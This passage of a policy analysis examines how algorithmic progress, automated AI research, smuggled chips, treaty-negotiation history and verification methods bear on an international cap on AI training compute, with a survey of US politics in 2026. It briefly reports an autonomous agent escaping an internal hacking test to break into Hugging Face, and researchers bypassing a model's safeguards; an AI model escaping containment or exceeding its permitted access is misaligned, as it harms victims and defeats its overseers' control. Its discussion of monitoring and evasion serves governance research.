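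Distributed training, in which one training run uses many separate sites, raises M instead, because the unmonitored run is no longer limited to a single small cluster. If a cheat could combine 100 such clusters without losing efficiency, the margin of 1,000 would drop to 10, and governments would lose 4.2 years at 3x a year or 2.6 years at 6x. In practice the sites would waste some of their capacity waiting for one another's data, so the loss would be smaller. Better distributed training methods would bring the loss closer to those figures.

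### Would automated research speed this up?

All these estimates come from a time when people did most AI research. If AI systems took over that research, g could rise. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might lead to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. Its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Both companies are trying to automate their own research.

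Their argument begins with the number of AI researchers that one company could run. OpenAI has enough inference chips to generate about 10^13 tokens (pieces of text) a day, and models use around 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with uncertainty ranging from 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would need no more compute to run than today's models. These AI researchers would improve the software, so the same chips could run more or better AI researchers, who would improve it further.

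Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues write the growth of software quality A as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is research effort, λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra effort, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is above 1.

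Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, although two of the three intervals extend below 1. With the average values of λ and β, each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then about a year and a half after full automation, progress would be ten times faster and the margin of 1,000 would be gone. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the margin would last three years and nine months.

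The main objection is that researchers also need compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, while experiments took the rest. Millions of automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Chan and colleagues accept that an explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, but say that nobody knows whether they must. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AI might improve those predictions.

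Ho argues that if much past progress came from running a few good designs at larger scale, the historical data overstate the effect of research effort, and the estimate of r is too high. He now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before, but doesn't rule it out. Other obstacles are a shortage of training data, tasks that AI can't yet do, and training runs that take three months or more however fast the researchers think.

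Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and asked how much more productive research becomes with each additional point. Acceleration would sustain itself if

(return to research) × (productivity gain per point) × 6.5 > 1

where 6.5 is the number of points gained for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. The productivity gain would then have to be at least 15 percent per point. Anthropic's engineers reported being about four times as productive with Claude, over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That makes 9 percent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the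 engineers probably overstated their gain.

This result depends heavily on g. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency is the 2024 estimate for pre-training. If we use Ho's 10x instead and change nothing else, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 percent, which is below 9 percent. Research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold recently, which would push the threshold back up. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that self-sustaining acceleration hasn't begun. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to keep rising.

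AI companies report that AI is quickly doing more of their research and development. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures that AI completed 1 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26 percent in August. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model chose a better next step in a project than human researchers did 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

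These numbers measure how much work AI does, not g. A company could automate most of its coding without speeding up research much if experiments were the bottleneck. To estimate g, governments would need figures that the companies don't publish, such as the compute used in recent training runs and how research budgets divide between staff, experiments and AI researchers. Even a good estimate might come too late to serve as a warning. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that AI research can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can also be rapid without being self-amplifying.

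A treaty could still limit automated research, because millions of AIs doing research would have to run in the large data centres that inspectors would already be watching. However, the draft permits inference on existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish research from ordinary use, which is harder than distinguishing training from inference.

### Smuggled chips and Chinese factories

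Chips spread more slowly than better methods, but they also raise M. A fifth of the smuggled chips in China could perform 10^27 FLOP in three months, but a cluster that big would be very hard to hide. A more realistic danger is a site with around 1,000 chips, which foreign intelligence services might miss. One such site would cut the time left from 6.3 years to 2.5 if methods improve 3x a year, and from 3.9 years to 1.5 if they improve 6x a year.

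Chinese factories add less computing power than their importance in political debate might suggest, but they could still make more than enough chips to break a cap. Huawei's output in 2026 is expected to be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, far too little to match American companies. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world added the equivalent of about 15 million H100s in 2025, mostly Nvidia's. Even 4 percent of Nvidia's output that year would have been equivalent to at least 300,000 H100s, over twenty times what a three-month training run of 10^26 FLOP needs.

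If China joins an agreement, inspectors could track Huawei's output from the factory, and only the smuggled chips would be hard to find. If it doesn't, a cap wouldn't apply to China, and controls such as the American licensing rule of November 2026 could only slow its progress. More Chinese compute would also make cheating more tempting under a joint pause. In Gan's illustrative model, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

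### Lowering the thresholds

Governments could respond to better algorithms by lowering the limits, and the draft treaty lets officials do so quickly. To keep up with progress of 10x a year, they would have to cut the cap within two years from 10^24 FLOP to 10^22, the level below which the draft lets anyone train without permission. At 3x a year, the same cut could take just over four years. Each reduction would stop more harmless work, and the technical body would have to grant more exceptions for uses such as medicine.

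A lower cap restrains only developers who obey it or whom inspectors can detect. To keep hidden training runs small, governments would also have to reduce the number of chips that people may own without monitoring. Lowering that number from 16 H100s to one would add 2.5 years at 3x a year, 1.5 years at 6x, and eight months at 60x. It would also extend inspections to anyone with a machine worth about $30,000, including many university departments and small firms. To lower the limit further, governments would have to monitor consumer graphics cards.

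Reporting and audit rules can last much longer, because they only have to cover the developers who reach new capabilities first, and large clusters keep their advantage under such rules. The compute used for the biggest training runs has grown about 5x a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so regulators could raise a threshold and still cover the leading developers. A developer with 1 percent of a leader's compute would need 4.2 years to match the leader's current model if training efficiency improved 3x a year, or two years at 10x, as long as nobody leaked or published the model. Governments could use that time to prepare defences, such as by having the leader's model find and fix security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not work in biotechnology, where attackers could keep an advantage even if defenders have a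 better model.

A cap reduces this advantage, since the largest companies could no longer legally train anything bigger than a cheat could train in secret. They would still have far more chips for running models, and they would keep the models they built before the agreement, some of which used over 100 times more compute than the cap allows. If training efficiency improved 10x a year, a cheat training at the level of the cap would need about two years to match a model trained with 100 times as much compute.

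## How long do governments take to agree?

Rival governments have usually taken years to agree on arms limits, and the slowest agreements were mostly those that let foreign inspectors in. The four treaties in the table below that did so took between six and a half and seventeen years to get from formal talks to working inspections. If training methods improve 3x to 10x a year, a cap on training compute with the assumed thousandfold margin might stay workable for only three to six years, which is less time than any of the four treaties took.

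In the table, talks begin with formal negotiations on the agreement itself. Verification counts as working once inspectors can start their visits.

| Agreement | First talks to signature | Signature to entry into force | Entry into force to working verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946): international control of atomic energy | Never signed; talks stopped after 3 years | – | – |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963): no nuclear tests above ground | 4 years 9 months | 2 months | No inspections; states used their own sensors |
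| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968): no new nuclear powers | 2 years 11 months | 1 year 8 months | 1 year 11 months for the first country |
| SALT I (1972): US-Soviet missile limits | 2 years 6 months | 4 months | No inspections; satellites were already in orbit |
| Accident notification convention (1986): warning of nuclear accidents | 2 months | 1 month | No inspections |
| Montreal Protocol (1987): cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals | 9 months | 1 year 3 months | No inspections; countries report their own figures |
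| INF Treaty (1987): no US or Soviet intermediate-range missiles | 6 years | 6 months | 1 month |
| START I (1991): cuts in long-range nuclear weapons | 9 years 1 month | 3 years 4 months | 3 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 12 years 10 months | 4 years 3 months | About 1 month |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996): no nuclear tests anywhere | 2 years 8 months | Not in force after 30 years | Sensors running, no inspections |
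| WHO Pandemic Agreement (2025) | 3 years 3 months to adoption | Not in force | No inspections |

The length of the talks depends heavily on which meeting counts as the start. The Montreal Protocol took nine months from December 1986, but governments had begun negotiating the framework convention behind it in January 1982. The protocol was also quick to agree because its first version only halved the use of the main chemicals over about a decade, and members could tighten the schedule later without ratifying a new treaty. A compute agreement could likewise start with modest thresholds and let members tighten them later without a new treaty.

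How soon an agreement takes effect depends on whose approval it needs. The accident notification convention needed the consent of only three countries. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty needs ratification by all 44 countries on a list of states with nuclear technology, and some, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. START I was delayed because the Soviet Union broke up five months after signing, which left its long-range missiles in four countries. The WHO agreement needs 60 ratifications, and countries could not sign it until they had settled an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens. In 1972 President Nixon avoided needing two-thirds of the Senate by asking both houses of Congress to approve the SALT I limits on offensive missiles by simple majority.

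Inspections began within months of a treaty taking effect when governments had prepared in advance. The US set up an inspection agency within six weeks of signing the INF Treaty, and staff of the future chemical weapons inspectorate spent four years recruiting and training before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. Inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty were slower to start because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) first had to work out what its inspectors could do. It agreed on its model for these inspections thirteen years after its founding, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the wider non-proliferation system took decades to build and still has significant gaps.

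### Counting the failures

Lists like this one tend to leave out failed talks, because they have no signing date and few people remember them. The Baruch Plan is a failure that people do remember. In June 1946 the US offered to give up its atomic bombs once an international authority controlled all dangerous nuclear work and could punish violators without a veto. The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. The UN commission in charge stopped work in July 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb a month later. The technology had spread before the rivals agreed, which is also what running out of time would mean for compute regulation.

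The table could also include two more failures. Governments negotiated from 1995 to 2001 on inspections for the ban on biological weapons, until the US rejected the draft. American drug companies had lobbied against it because they feared losing trade secrets, and AI companies would have similar worries about inspectors in their data centres. Diplomats also got a mandate in 1995 to negotiate a treaty to stop production of nuclear material for weapons, and they have still not produced a text.

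These omissions change the median a great deal. Among the eight agreements in the table that came into force, the median time from first talks to a working agreement (including working inspections, if it has any) is about 5.7 years. Adding the three that failed or are unfinished, and counting them as slower than all the others, raises the median to 6.6 years. Adding the two failures from the 1990s as well raises it to 12.7. The list is too short and hand-picked to predict anything, but a planner who looked only at successes would be much too optimistic.

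Counting from the start of talks can also bias the estimate in the other direction, because talks often open long before both sides want a deal, and the agreement period begins only when enough governments do. The INF negotiations began in November 1981, but the Soviet delegation walked out two years later and stayed away until 1985. In February 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev stopped insisting that any deal on intermediate-range missiles also limit American missile defences. He and Ronald Reagan signed the treaty nine months later, and inspectors began work in July 1988, sixteen months after he changed his position.

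Those sixteen months are probably the best precedent for how fast two willing rivals can set up intrusive inspections. They would fit inside the three to six years for a compute cap. But the negotiators had been arguing over the details since 1981, and their inspectors had to count missiles, which is easier than finding out what a computer is calculating.

### Five months after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told nobody abroad. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening. Within three weeks, the leaders of the large Western economies and Gorbachev had all called for an international warning system.

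Government experts met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August 1986 and drafted two conventions, one on notification and one on emergency assistance. An IAEA conference adopted both on 26 September, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. The notification convention took effect a month later.

The experts could draw heavily on guidelines the IAEA had already published on which accidents to report and what information to exchange. Those guidelines were voluntary until the accident led governments to make them obligatory.

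It was also a light obligation. A country whose accident might spread radiation across a border must promptly tell the countries at risk what happened, where and when, and share what it knows about the release. It does not have to change how it runs its reactors or let anyone in to check. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, which the nuclear powers only promised to report voluntarily.

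Rules on reactor safety took far longer, even though Chernobyl had shown the need for them. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, eight years after the disaster, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports rather than on inspectors. Chernobyl is therefore evidence only that a disaster can lead governments to agree within months on a duty to share information.

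### Ten days in Moscow

The 1963 nuclear test ban took ten days to negotiate, after nearly five years of failed talks. Public pressure for a ban began in 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met for seven weeks and agreed that a network of about 180 monitoring posts could police a ban. The US, Britain and the Soviet Union opened formal talks that October.

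The nuclear test ban talks stalled on underground tests, because instruments of the time could not reliably tell a small one from an earthquake. The Americans and British wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet leadership thought the inspectors would spy. By early 1963 the Soviets were offering two or three visits a year, and the Americans wanted seven.

In August 1962 the US and Britain had already proposed a way around the problem, a second draft treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It needed no inspectors because other countries could detect such tests from a distance. The Soviet Union rejected it. The Cuban missile crisis that October brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, and on 2 July 1963 Nikita Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and initialled a text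 on 25 July that was largely the same as the 1962 draft. Ministers signed it on 5 August. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September, and it took effect on 10 October. A week later the US launched its first pair of satellites built to detect nuclear explosions.

Measured from the final talks, this is the fastest arms treaty between rivals in the table. The three governments finished quickly because they dropped the proposed ban on underground tests, which they could not agree on. The US and the Soviet Union kept testing underground for almost three decades. France and China refused to sign and went on to test in the atmosphere. A stricter treaty that covered underground tests did not open for signature until 1996, 38 years after the talks began, and it is still not in force.

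In SALT I, the US and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers because satellites could count silos and submarines. They did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not see, and both countries then added warheads.

### Would a compute agreement be as quick?

An agreement requiring governments to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents would closely resemble the Chernobyl convention. It would cost little, need no inspectors and work with only a few members. The United States and China, which agreed this year on a channel for AI safety, could probably bring such an agreement into force within months if an incident frightened both.

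A cap on training has only some of the features that made the two fast agreements fast. It would need few parties at first, since most AI chips are in the US and China. A draft has also been published, but by a research institute, whereas the US and British governments tabled the 1962 text. There has also been less technical preparation. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the first workshop of its kind on verifying AI treaties, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. About 40 people came from companies, universities, think tanks and non-profits, whereas in 1958 the superpowers sent official delegations to do the equivalent work.

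A compute cap would impose heavier duties than the 1963 test ban, which let weapons laboratories continue testing underground. The cap would stop work that AI companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars to pursue. It would also need wider participation. Ending American and Soviet tests covered by the 1963 ban was still beneficial despite French and Chinese tests, but a dangerous model trained in a country outside a compute agreement could be copied everywhere.

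Verification is the biggest difference between regulating compute and banning nuclear tests. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) say in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Detecting a nuclear explosion is enough to establish a violation, but finding a data centre by satellite doesn't show whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

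Governments could copy SALT I and limit things that satellites can see, such as the number and size of large data centres. Such a limit could be quick to agree and check. But it would restrict ordinary use of AI as well as training, and it would not cover small sites once methods had improved enough for those to matter. A cap on training itself would require inspections inside the data centres.

### What inspectors would have to find out

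*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how governments might verify compliance. It covers only uses of thousands of advanced chips over several months, and divides the work into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a data centre did the computing its operator declared, that this computing was within the rules, that the known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheat would exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst, so doing the other three well would not help.

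They describe six methods, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks, so the agreement could survive if one failed. Three rely on people. Governments could protect and reward whistleblowers, let inspectors interview staff, and use their own intelligence services. These methods could expose a secret project because many people would have to keep quiet about it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. The methods would be less effective if a small, loyal team could do the work with AI, and nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

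Two methods use devices attached to existing equipment. Network taps would record a sample of the data passing between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with what the operator had declared. Sensors such as power meters would show roughly how much computing the chips had done in total. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the declared jobs to confirm them, and check whether the declared jobs add up to that total. The operator would have to explain any large difference.

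Using one sensor per chip would be more precise but expensive, because governments would have to make and install millions of them. One per rack would be cheaper but would make it easier to hide work. The strongest taps would also require changes to the proprietary hardware that connects the chips.

The sixth method builds the checks into the chips, which would keep secure records of what they run. It would give inspectors the clearest view, but today's chips are probably not secure enough. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant security features. Hardware flaws often cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion, based on Baker and colleagues' figures.

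Baker and colleagues conclude that governments would need fairly little preparation to use the methods that rely on people. A cheater could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

### Weeks, years and new chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart of MIRI, gives the most specific lead times, which date from November 2024. The table combines these estimates with Baker and colleagues' judgement on the methods that rely on people.

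| Method | Time before use | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Short notice | A loyal team may keep the secret |
| Declarations, inspectors and cameras at known sites | At once | Governments must grant access |
| Register of who owns chips and where they are | Under a year | Millions of chips already sold |
| Secure processor in a tamper-proof case beside each chip | 1 to 2 years to develop, 1 more to make and fit | Inspectors must first find the chips |
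| New chips with secure built-in checks | At least 2 years, then over a year to replace most old chips | Rivals must trust the design and the factory |

If governments were willing to let inspectors in, they could start declaring sites, counting chips and installing cameras within weeks, because none of these steps requires new technology. Showing what the chips are doing is harder, because the devices needed for that don't exist yet. Until they do, inspectors would have to stay on site continuously or have the chips switched off.

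Switching off the power is crude but easy to check. Koopmanschap and Barten treat it as the last resort that makes the rest of the system reliable, because a single operator can do it for a whole building. The slow cabling in the draft treaty is milder, because it allows inference but not large training runs. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping fast connections only within small groups of chips, such as 128, and think this would require only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to the operator's code.

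Governments can reach an agreement before new technology is ready, but they must give up more while they wait for it. An agreement that took effect next month would require foreign inspectors in every large data centre and possibly leave many chips idle, which would cost companies money and make leaders less willing to sign. With two or three years of preparation, governments could keep more chips running and reveal fewer secrets.

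The INF Treaty is a precedent for starting inspections before all the equipment is ready. American inspectors began work outside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk in July 1988, but the X-ray machine for checking sealed missile containers was not in use until 1990. For more than a year and a half, the inspectors relied on simpler checks.

Technical plans became more definite in 2026, but it is not clear that they are closer to use. In June, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposed a system that could quickly be added to existing data centres. Network taps would record the work, and each side would rerun parts of it on computers it trusts, then compare results under controls that protect confidential information. One aim of the paper was to find out where researchers disagree about what to build. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without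 Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording at the data centre's connection to the outside world, so that inspectors would watch one cable route instead of thousands of chips.

American policy researchers are still asking for basic verification facilities. In 2026 IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended that the US government and industry form a consortium to build prototypes, open hardware test sites and construct one fully verifiable data centre. Governments might be able to try verification sooner through export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses checking a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers, and suggests that such checks could later help verify wider agreements.

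Estimates of the total time therefore still run to years from the start of a serious effort. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres "within a few years" if they worked hard at it. They would need special monitoring hardware in the data centres and a separate computing site that both sides trust. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought developers could design and test one version of the secure processor in under two years. Two years later, the remaining time has hardly shrunk, because the work advances only when someone funds it. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for this type of device in 2024, and between $2 million and $10 million announced for related hardware in 2025.

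None of this equipment helps with chips that inspectors cannot find. Epoch AI's data, which Koopmanschap and Barten use, cover 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that hold 15 percent of them, though it looked only for large sites. It has traced 15.7 million chips to a particular company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million, and smaller companies or unknown owners hold 3.4 million. Governments with police powers and sales records could do much better than researchers working from public sources, but no one has shown how long the search would take. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, because small sites look like ordinary buildings.

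The search has to happen when the agreement begins, and each year of delay makes it harder. The devices can come later. In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a test case, the US and China agree in 2029 and pause frontier development in 2035. Those six years would be enough to develop and install everything in the table of lead times. Over the same period, the compute needed to train a given model would fall about 700-fold if methods improved 3x a year, and a millionfold if they improved 10x a year.

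## Do jumps in capability make governments want to regulate?

Political scientists who study how laws change find that policy usually stays much the same for years and then changes a great deal in a short time, and that the size of a problem is a poor guide to when it will change. They would therefore doubt the invented example's assumption that governments want limits as soon as AI reaches a certain level of ability. Four of their theories make different predictions about fast AI progress, and American politics in 2026 offers a first test of them.

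### Why policy changes in bursts

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three streams that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists draft solutions, often years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. A big change becomes possible when the three come together. Kingdon calls this a policy window, and it usually closes soon after it opens. Fast AI progress would quickly give officials more problems to address, but it wouldn't bring elections forward. If Congress could act only after an election, and an alarming incident were equally likely at any point in the two years between elections, the average wait between the incident and the next election would be a year,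 however fast AI was improving.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) is about focusing events, which are sudden, fairly rare, harmful events that the public and officials learn about at the same time. They matter most when organised groups are ready to make use of them. Congress had been arguing for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and the Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months later. If Birkland is right, gains in capability alone would change little, because a higher test score harms nobody, and faster progress would bring regulation forward only by causing a warning shot, a harmful or alarming incident short of catastrophe that could change political opinion.

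Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), explain why policy stays the same for so long. A small group of officials and companies controls an issue, and a favourable public image protects them. When that image worsens, opponents take the issue to courts, states and other committees, and policy changes quickly. Baumgartner and Jones call this pattern punctuated equilibrium, and civilian nuclear power in the United States is one of their main examples. Faster AI progress should make the sudden change happen sooner, but AI might still be more capable by the time it happens. If a law takes two years to pass once the pressure is high enough, AI in the invented example gains 20 points in those two years at 10 points a year, and 60 points at 30 points a year.

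*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes how public attention to a problem fades. People discover the problem with alarm, expect a quick solution, realise how much a solution would require and lose interest. They lose interest soonest when most of them don't suffer from the problem directly and when powerful groups benefit from its causes, both of which are true of the risks from advanced AI. Frequent incidents could keep people interested. If each one held the public's interest for four months, three evenly spaced incidents a year would be enough. But people may get used to incidents, which is why Birkland's focusing events have to be rare.

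### Mythos and the June order

The US government responded to more capable AI before any disaster happened. In June 2026 Anthropic was limiting its Mythos model to a small group of partners, such as big technology companies and banks (Fortune, 2026). On 2 June President Trump signed an order to expand federal oversight of advanced AI, largely out of fear of cyberattacks. He had abolished Biden's reporting rules 17 months earlier, but PPC Land (2026) calls the new order's logic "structurally identical" to theirs, since both let the government look at powerful models before the public can use them.

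Companies weakened the order before Trump signed it. An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump put off signing in late May after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. The final version, which Defense One covered in *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), allows 30 days.

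Later that month the Commerce Department put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find security flaws and show how to exploit them. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls before the end of June.

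Both cases support the idea that jumps in capability prompt governments to act. But it was the executive branch that acted, using powers it already had, and it can withdraw such measures as quickly as it adopts them.

### An intrusion and a bill two days later

In July an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agent ran on OpenAI models, including one the company hadn't released, and had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) linked the bill to the intrusion.

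Two days is hardly enough time to write a bill with cost tests and a scale of penalties, so the sponsors had probably been working on it already. The bill also fits the incident badly. It covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents outside structured testing, but the intrusion began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. Kingdon would expect this pattern, in which sponsors already have a solution and attach it to a problem that only roughly fits.

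The intrusion was a weak focusing event by Birkland's standards. It was sudden and unusual, but the public learned of it from company announcements, and the obvious victim was another AI company. Two months later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus among lawmakers. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". The lack of a law doesn't show that the incident had no effect, since the Exxon Valdez oil spill hadn't produced one after the same amount of time either.

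### A voluntary accord in seventeen days

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that other AI leaders also said governments could help supervise development, but that it was unclear how much oversight those leaders would accept. None of the four theories deals much with an industry that asks for limits on itself. Baumgartner and Jones come closest, because a company that calls its own product dangerous damages the favourable image that protects it.

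The president did not change his mind about laws. At the United Nations ten days later, he repeated his opposition to global control of AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). On 29 September he and six technology companies signed the White House accord. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump called it morally binding (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, December 2026).

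In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the administration and the signatories agreed on dates. The companies committed to hiring auditors by the end of the year and to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim for independent board committees to meet by the same day, CNA reported.

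The accord was signed 17 days after Amodei's essay, and its first standards are due four months after signature, a pace no statute could match. Like the Chernobyl notification convention, it was fast because it required little. A company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. The accord could even delay legislation if voters and lawmakers take it as a sign that somebody is dealing with the problem.

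### What did Americans vote on?

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, taking at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to their 44. In an NBC exit poll that asked about AI and data centres together, 56 percent of voters called them a "crucial or major factor" in their choice.

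Voters in ten states also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and chose new limits in 40. Many are narrower than the headlines suggested. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) says that the most common type in the Midwest caps a site's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and that some measures apply for only 180 days. The Kansas measures were among the strictest. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes one that puts a ten-year ban on facilities using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, which only another public vote can reverse.

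These votes were mainly about electricity, water, land and having a say. In Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), an organiser in Florida said that people on their doorsteps kept bringing up utility bills and data centres. More than half of the measures began with citizens' petitions, and 77 percent of voters across them rejected data-centre development.

A power cap of this kind would do little to limit advanced AI. A site that draws 25 megawatts could hold about 25,000 H100s, based on the satellite researchers' figure of 10,000 chips for 10 megawatts. That many chips could perform 10^26 FLOP, California's reporting threshold, in about seven weeks. A developer who needed more could build in another county. The measures may slow the growth of compute a little, because new sites will take longer to approve, but no one can learn from them what the chips are used for.

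The new Congress has some mandate on AI, but a weaker one than its members claim. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Greg Casar, who chairs the progressives in the House, called the result an early tremor of an AI earthquake. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that data centres helped to shape key races. But CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit polls that the election was a referendum on Trump, and that voters who thought the economy was bad chose Democrats. Many Democrats would therefore have won without mentioning AI.

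The Senate responded first to electricity costs. On 9 November it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also have regulators protect households from the power costs of data centres. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists it alongside many bills on frontier models (the most advanced ones), none of which had nearly as much support. Permit reform has its own supporters, so the vote doesn't only reflect anger about data centres.

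### Capability, incidents or electricity bills?

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, which allows opinion to be compared before and after an event. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022, then rose to 52 percent by August 2023. In June 2025 it was 50 percent.

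The jump came in the months after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when millions of people tried a capable chatbot for the first time and prominent researchers warned of extinction. There had been no disaster, and data centres were not yet a national issue, so a leap in capability that people could see for themselves seems to have moved opinion in this case. But AI improved enormously over the next two years and the figure did not rise, which suggests that opinion does not follow capability closely.

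The 2026 polls are harder to interpret because their questions differ. In September, 64 percent of Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that two-thirds of voters in NBC's election-day exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. Without a matching figure from June, these polls don't show whether the Hugging Face intrusion, the September warnings or something else changed opinion.

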